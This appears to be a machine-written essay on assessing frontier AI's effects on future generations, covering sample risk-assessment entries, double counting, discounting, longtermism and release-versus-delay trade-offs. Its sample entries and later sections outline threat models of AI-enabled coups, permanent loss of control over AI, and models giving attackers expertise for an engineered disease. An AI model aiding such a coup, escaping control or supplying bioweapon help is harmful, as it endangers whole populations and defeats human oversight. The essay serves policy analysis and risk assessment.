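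Mantelero also lists the Turing proposal among models that rely on checklists. He considers generic checklists too limited unless experts adapt them to the system and its setting. Future generations illustrate this limit, since an assessor can tick "over 60 years" without explaining how anyone would be affected.

Mantelero's own method treats numbers and reversibility differently. He measures exposure as the share of the affected group that could suffer the harm, not as a share of the whole population. Everyone born under the Charter would live under it, so exposure would already be at its maximum, and adding future people would not raise this score either. But he counts the effort needed to reverse a harm as part of its severity, and considers duration when judging its gravity. Both would raise the score for lock-in, and neither requires an estimate of how many people will ever live.

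### Sample entries

A score is of little use without a description of the harm. The entries below are invented examples and assume an assessment date of 1 January 2027.

| Field | Welfare-eligibility tool | Frontier model: lock-in | Frontier model: extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The tool wrongly rejects parents with irregular earnings | A small group takes lasting control of a state | An engineered disease kills everyone |
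| Causal path | The tool copies mistakes in past decisions; families fall into debt; children born later grow up poorer | Insiders use an unrestricted copy to plan a coup; AI systems replace soldiers and officials who might refuse orders; elections stop mattering | The model gives an attacker expertise they lack; the attacker makes and releases the disease; health services fail to contain it |
| Group | Children born after the assessment to rejected families | People born in that state after the assessment | Children born between the assessment and the event |
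| Right or interest | Social security, health | Self-determination, genuine elections, freedom of thought | Life |
| Period | Use from 2027 to 2037; effects until about 2055 | From a coup in the 2030s, with no known end | From release, for as long as anyone can use the model or a copy |
| Reversibility | High for lost money, lower for a child's early years | Fairly high in the first days; very low once AI controls the army and police | None |
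| Evidence | Error rates for each type of family; research on child poverty | Tests of the model's planning and hacking skills; access records; no past case | Tests with biologists; expert surveys; no past case |
| Measure | A caseworker checks each rejection; payments continue during appeals | Nobody can use the unrestricted model alone; outside auditors read the access records | Block dangerous biological advice; protect the model from theft; delay release if tests fail |

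The welfare tool's effects continue until 2055, when a child born in the last year of its use, 2037, will turn 18. Article 27 would require the agency to state only the ten years of intended use. The entry covers only children born after the assessment, so the parents and their living children need their own entry, which should come first because their losses are more immediate and the evidence for them is better.

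In the extinction column, the group includes only children born after the assessment whom the disease would kill. Everyone alive on the assessment date belongs in a second entry. The loss of humanity's future belongs in a third, which has no group of rights-holders.

An assessor who does not think future people have rights can use the same table and write "interest in staying alive" instead of "right to life". The hazard, the causal path and the measures stay the same, so disagreement about rights does not justify leaving the entry blank. The disagreement does affect what the company may owe and to whom.

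The evidence for the two frontier hazards is much weaker than for the welfare tool. Tests can show that a model gives useful biological advice, but not how likely an attacker is to use it or whether the disease would kill everyone. The Council of Europe ties the probability estimate to the kind, quantity and quality of the available information. An assessor could follow this by writing "possible, with weak evidence for the last two steps" instead of a precise figure, so that readers can see which part of the argument needs more work.

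### How a reviewer can recognise a poor entry

A developer might submit this entry: "Future generations: AI may have catastrophic and irreversible effects on humanity. Severity: very high. Measure: continuous monitoring." Few people would disagree with it, but it would not help anyone decide whether to release the model.

The entry's main fault is that it describes no causal path from the model to the harm, and without one nobody can show that a measure reduces the risk. A reviewer can check for this fault by replacing the model's name with that of another system. If the entry would work just as well for a hiring tool, it does not describe how this model could cause the harm. The reviewer can then ask which step in the path each measure would interrupt. Monitoring might detect an insider's attempt to use the unrestricted model, but by itself it would not stop a disease that an attacker had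 already released.

The entry also has no time period. "Long-term" is not enough, because it could mean ten years or a thousand. A reviewer should look for when the harm could begin, when it would end, if ever, and when people could no longer reverse it. The reviewer can then use these dates to find mistakes. If the effects last from 2027 to 2030, everyone born after the assessment will be three or younger by the end. An entry about future generations would therefore be strange for a three-year hiring project, but sensible for a system that allocates care to newborn babies.

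Another common error is to put living children and people not yet born into one group. For example, an entry on "children and future generations" may cite only a panel of teenagers as evidence. A reviewer can ask for two entries, one for children alive on the date of the assessment and one for people born after it.

The line between living people and future generations moves when the assessor updates the form. A child born in June 2027 belongs to future generations in the January assessment but counts as living in a 2028 revision. If the assessor copies the old figure for future generations and adds a new figure for the living, the child is counted twice. The assessor should therefore date each version and recalculate the figures for both groups.

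Extinction makes double counting especially easy. In the earlier example of extinction in 2036, the 9 billion victims already include the 1.25 billion children born after the assessment, so an assessor who writes "9 billion people, plus 1.25 billion members of future generations" counts those children twice. An assessor would make a similar mistake by entering the end of humanity's future both as a loss to humankind and as a violation of the rights of billions of people who will never be born.

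An assessment form can list several rights for the same people without double counting them. A lock-in could violate both Tomas's right to vote and his freedom of thought, and Mantelero's approach requires a separate judgment on each. Adding the victims of the two violations together would count Tomas twice. A reviewer can prevent this by asking for one count of the people in each group and then a list of the rights at stake for them.

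## Weighing future people against people now alive

An assessor who has recorded the harm to future people still has to advise whether to release the model, delay it or cancel it. Counting future people often does not change that advice, because people now alive already have strong reasons to avoid a catastrophe. But people now alive may also have a lot to gain from getting advanced AI soon, and then their interests can conflict with those of people born later.

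### Spending on safety for the sake of the living

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes even if future generations do not matter. They use standard cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost.

In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley consider nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Using the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates, they put the chance of such a catastrophe at 17% or more over the next century, or about 1.85% per decade. On those figures, an American alive today would have about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

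Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures, including vaccine research, arms control and AI safety research, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. They assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, and value that reduction in four steps:

1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in the catastrophe.
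2. With 330 million Americans, a cut of 0.1 points saves 181,500 American lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the whole benefit comes after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

About $517 billion of this goes to Americans who are already alive, so the package is worth buying without counting anyone born later or anyone abroad. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

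The argument's weakest part is the size of the risk reduction, which they call plausible but do not demonstrate. On their most cautious figures, the package must prevent a catastrophe in about one case in 1,600 to break even. They also allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, so an assessor cannot use their totals to show that a particular safety test is worth its cost.

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies similar reasoning to AI alone. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, which is more than a year's GDP per person. The best level of spending is lower because money cannot remove the whole risk. Nobody knows how effective the spending would be, so Jones tries a wide range of values. In most of his scenarios, the best level is still at least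 1% of GDP a year (about $280 billion for the United States), and the average is above 8%, even though he gives no weight to future generations. The exceptions are mostly cases where the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it.

### What the living could gain from AI

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for faster growth. In its first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year but has a 1% chance of ending humanity for each year of use. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If that value falls slowly, people should use the AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it falls faster, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should not start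 at all.

In his second model, society either adopts AI and takes a single risk of extinction, or never adopts it. This table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| How fast extra consumption loses value | AI raises growth to 10% | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly | 35% | 57% |
| Faster | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Longer life makes such a difference because extra years don't lose value the way a second car does. Under the two more cautious assumptions, even infinite consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1% or 2.6%.

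Jones also found that giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. If AI only makes people richer, the acceptable risk falls towards zero, because extinction would destroy an enormous future. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because future people would live longer too, and with enough weight on the future their gains outweigh almost any risk.

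This result depends on the choice being between AI now and no AI ever. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. If society can wait, people born in 2100 would get the longer lives whether it adopted AI in 2030 or 2035, so they would lose little from the delay and have a better chance of existing. People who die during the delay would lose the most.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Nick Bostrom considers superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from the standpoint of people who already exist. He compares it to risky surgery for a fatal illness. People now alive have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%, since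 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. If AI medicine added only 20 years, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

That calculation again compares launching now with never launching, so Bostrom then asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Suppose the risk starts at 20%. If research removes 1% of the remaining risk each year, launching immediately is best under his formula, because waiting reduces the risk too little to justify the delay. At 10% a year the best delay is about eight months, and at 50% it is about two and a half years. At 90% it falls to about fifteen months, because research removes most of the risk so quickly.

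The formula probably overstates the harm of delay. It assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year for people now alive, which means 205 million deaths a year among 8.2 billion people. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. With that lower rate, the eight-month delay becomes about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the short delays clearly depend on the assumed constant rate of 2.5%.

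In a more detailed model, Bostrom assumes that safety research works fastest once researchers can study the finished system. He therefore favours moving quickly towards a capable system, then pausing for months or a few years before its full release. He adds that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want an earlier launch than people who are healthy and comfortable.

Bostrom denies that his models alone support any particular policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he wrote that he would not argue that a standpoint limited to existing people is the correct one, all things considered. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, still reads the paper as a case for rushing, and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. An assessor can cite the paper for what people now alive might lose through delay, but not for how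 to weigh that loss against harm to later generations, which Bostrom left for future work.

### A worked example of one year's delay

To see when counting future people would change a decision, suppose a developer could delay a model by a year, and that the model would otherwise have prevented every death in the world during that year. The delay would then result in 62 million deaths. This assumption is deliberately extreme, since no medicine could reach everyone on launch day, and it makes the case for speed as strong as possible.

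If extinction would kill 8.2 billion people, each percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 82 million expected deaths. The delay would save as many lives as it loses, 62 million, if it cut the risk by 62/82 of a percentage point, or about 0.76 points. Counting more people among those lost to extinction lowers that figure.

| Who counts | Number of people | Cut in extinction risk at which delay breaks even |
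|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 8.2 billion | 0.76 points |
| Everyone alive at an extinction ten years from now | 9 billion | 0.69 points |
| People alive today and 10 billion births by 2100 | 18.2 billion | 0.34 points |

The only future people counted in the second row are the roughly 1.25 billion children who would be born after the assessment and then killed in the extinction. The third row is more controversial, because most of the 10 billion would never be born if extinction came soon, and the figure of 0.34 treats never being born as a loss equal to death. An assessor who rejects that view should use the second row.

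Counting future people changes the decision only within a narrow range, when a year's delay cuts the risk by between 0.34 and 0.76 points. A cut of a full point justifies the delay even if only people now alive count, while a cut of 0.2 points does not justify it on any row. If the model would have prevented a tenth of the deaths, all three break-even figures would be a tenth as large, and the range would run from 0.034 to 0.076 points.

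Nobody can estimate extinction risk to a tenth of a percentage point, so an assessor will rarely know whether a real decision falls within the range. Asking what safety work would happen during the year may be more useful than arguing about how many people to count.

### Discounting later lives

Discounting means giving a harm less weight the later it occurs. At a rate of 3% a year, a life in 100 years counts for about 1/19 of a life today, compared with about 9/10 at a rate of 0.1%. Shulman and Thornley report that American agencies have used rates between 2% and 7%. At 7%, one death today would outweigh more than 860 deaths a century from now.

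A discount rate can combine several reasons for giving future benefits less weight. Money can be invested, so $100 today may buy more safety later. People may also care less about something just because it happens later, which is called pure time preference. Finally, future people may never exist, perhaps because an asteroid kills everyone first. The economist Nicholas Stern used an annual rate of 0.1% for this last reason in his 2006 review of climate change. That rate corresponds to roughly a 10% chance that humanity does not survive a century.

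An assessor should separate how far in the future people would live from the chance that they never exist. If there is a 90% chance that anyone will be alive in 2126, multiplying the expected harm by 0.9 accounts for the chance that nobody will be there to suffer it, without treating a life in 2126 as less valuable. However, the 10% chance that nobody is alive must not include the risk from the model under review. Otherwise, a more dangerous model would make future people less likely to exist, so harm to them would count for less and the model would look safer than it is.

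Under Principle 6(e)(iii) of the Maastricht Principles, giving future lives and rights less value than present ones is discrimination. Liebenberg and colleagues specifically include "discounting the impacts and burdens of present conduct" on future generations, which clearly rules out pure time preference. They make no exception for uncertainty, but an assessor can reasonably read one into the text, because allowing for a 10% chance that people never exist does not value their lives less. The same allowance applies to people now alive, some of whom will die before a harm reaches them.

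Discounting changes the third row of the worked example. If the 10 billion births are spread evenly until 2100, a 3% rate reduces them to the equivalent of about 4 billion, and the break-even cut rises from 0.34 to 0.51 points. At a 0.1% rate, the break-even cut is 0.35 points.

Discounting has a larger effect on lock-in, because it makes duration almost irrelevant. If a regime does the same amount of harm every year, a 3% rate makes a permanent regime less than 6% worse than one that lasts a century. An assessor using this rate would give almost no weight to irreversibility beyond the first hundred years, or to harm done to Tomas, who is born in 2130 under the locked-in Charter.

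Discounting can favour a choice that delays benefits to people now alive. In Bostrom's models, pure time preference usually favours a later AI launch, because it reduces the value of the extra centuries of life that AI might bring but hardly changes the weight given to the risk of dying soon. If life after the launch would be much better, and not only longer, the same preference can favour an earlier launch. A company should therefore state its discount rate and also give the result without discounting.

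### The objection from vast numbers

There is no obvious reason to stop counting future people in 2100. Suppose humanity could survive long enough for a thousand trillion more people to live. If each of them counts as much as a living person, a delay that causes 62 million deaths would save as many lives in expectation as it loses if it lowered the risk of extinction by about one in 16 million. On that arithmetic, even a tiny improvement in humanity's chances of survival would outweigh almost any claim of a living person.

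Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most in the important decisions people make today. Its best-known defenders are MacAskill and the philosopher Hilary Greaves. The usual argument applies the total view of well-being to a future that could contain an enormous number of good lives. Shulman and Thornley object that a government policy based on this argument "overshoots", because the argument could justify cutting pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never meet anyone from outside. Voters would not accept such a policy, so no democracy could maintain it.

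Shulman and Thornley think that longtermists should support ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics rather than policies based on strong longtermism, because it would reduce the risk of catastrophe almost as much. They would add projects such as refuges to help civilisation recover, but only as far as living people are willing to pay for them. This is a good argument about what governments can do, but it does not show that strong longtermism is false, since a moral claim can be both true and unpopular. An assessor could also think that ending humanity would be exceptionally bad without believing that preventing it justifies any sacrifice, however great.

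A more direct reply is that people's claims do not simply add up. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician in a television station who is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him means interrupting a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him however many viewers there are, because none of them has a complaint as serious as his. Similarly, a government must not take away someone's basic rights in order to provide small benefits for a trillion future people.

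This reply is less decisive when the harms are equally serious. Many people who agree with Scanlon about the football match would still save five lives rather than one. If extinction would kill children born in 2030, their deaths would be as serious as those of today's patients, and the assessor cannot ignore how many children would die. Rights still limit how the government may protect these children, for example by forbidding it to kill ten healthy people to save them.

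The worked example treats a death from disease during a delay as equivalent to a death caused by AI, which is also a problem if people have rights. A developer who releases a model that kills people has arguably wronged them, while one who works more slowly on a cure has only failed to help sooner. On that view, 62 million deaths from disease do not offset 62 million killings. But a government that forbids a cure does more than fail to help, because it stops patients from getting something that others would provide. Regulators already do this when they hold back a new drug until trials are complete, and most people accept it if the trials have a clear purpose and an end.

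Another reply is that nobody has evidence that a delay lowers extinction risk by exactly one in 16 million, or even that such a small effect would be a reduction rather than an increase. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as by moving work to less careful countries or into secret military projects. Multiplying a guess by a thousand trillion does not improve the evidence for it, so an assessor can refuse to let very small, poorly supported probabilities decide a case.

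This caution does not apply to every estimate of AI risk. The median researcher's estimate of a 5% chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is not tiny, though it may be wrong. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that many longtermists consider AI the leading source of existential risk this century, so doubts about the arguments for that risk would also weaken the case for prioritizing AI risk over poverty or global health.

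Principle 7(c) of the Maastricht Principles protects living people, and disadvantaged groups in particular, from excessive restrictions made for future generations. It would prevent a government from cutting off medical care to pay for underground colonies, but its effect on an AI delay is less clear. If the delay held back a cancer treatment, a patient could say that it impaired her right to health, and Bostrom's point about the old, sick and poor suggests that disadvantaged groups might bear most of the harm. A government could reduce that conflict by letting developers release medical tools that do not carry the same risk, and by paying for existing treatments that poor patients cannot afford.

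### Who has to prove that their choice is safe

Under Principle 9(c), the burden of proof lies with those who want to "undertake or persist in the conduct", not with the people it might harm. The burden grows with the scale and scope of the threat and with how hard the harm would be to remedy. Since extinction is the largest and least reversible harm, a developer would have to provide very strong evidence that a frontier model was safe enough to release.

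The rule is harder to apply when delay carries risks too. Ordering a pause is also conduct, and patients may die because of it. Read strictly, Principle 9 does not cover most of those patients, because it concerns threats to future generations and they are already alive. But a pause can also threaten future people. Bostrom warns that enforcing one might require a powerful control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. That would be a route to lock-in, so the government ordering the pause would bear a burden of proof as well.

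If both sides had to prove that their choice was completely safe, neither could do anything. The last part of Principle 9(c) avoids this by making the burden of proof proportional to the threat. A one-year pause is irreversible for anyone who dies during it, but society can end the pause and release the model later, whereas it cannot undo an extinction. The developer who wants to release the model therefore needs stronger evidence than the government that wants a short pause. A permanent ban with worldwide surveillance would be much harder to reverse, so its supporters would need stronger evidence than supporters of a short pause.

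Supporters of a pause also have to explain how the extra time would make AI safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) distinguishes the danger of using an existing model, which accumulates every month, from the danger of moving to a stronger one. Slowing down by itself adds months of the first danger and leaves the second unchanged. A delay reduces the total danger only if safety research makes enough progress in the meantime.

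In one of Gan's scenarios, the chance of permanently losing control over AI is 75% if development proceeds at full speed. It falls to 8% if a company first devotes all its computing power to safety, then develops the same models up to a year later than planned while using all spare computing power for further safety research. Customers would receive no service for the first two years. Even if only one in fifty losses of control led to extinction, the extinction risk would fall by about 1.3 percentage points. That reduction would justify a year's delay even counting only people now alive.

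These percentages illustrate a model and are not a forecast. The 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes. A developer who wants to release now and a government that wants to wait are both guessing at that rate. The assessor should ask the developer for evidence that the model is already safe enough. The assessor should also ask the government what research would take place during the pause, what result would end it, and what would happen if the research failed.
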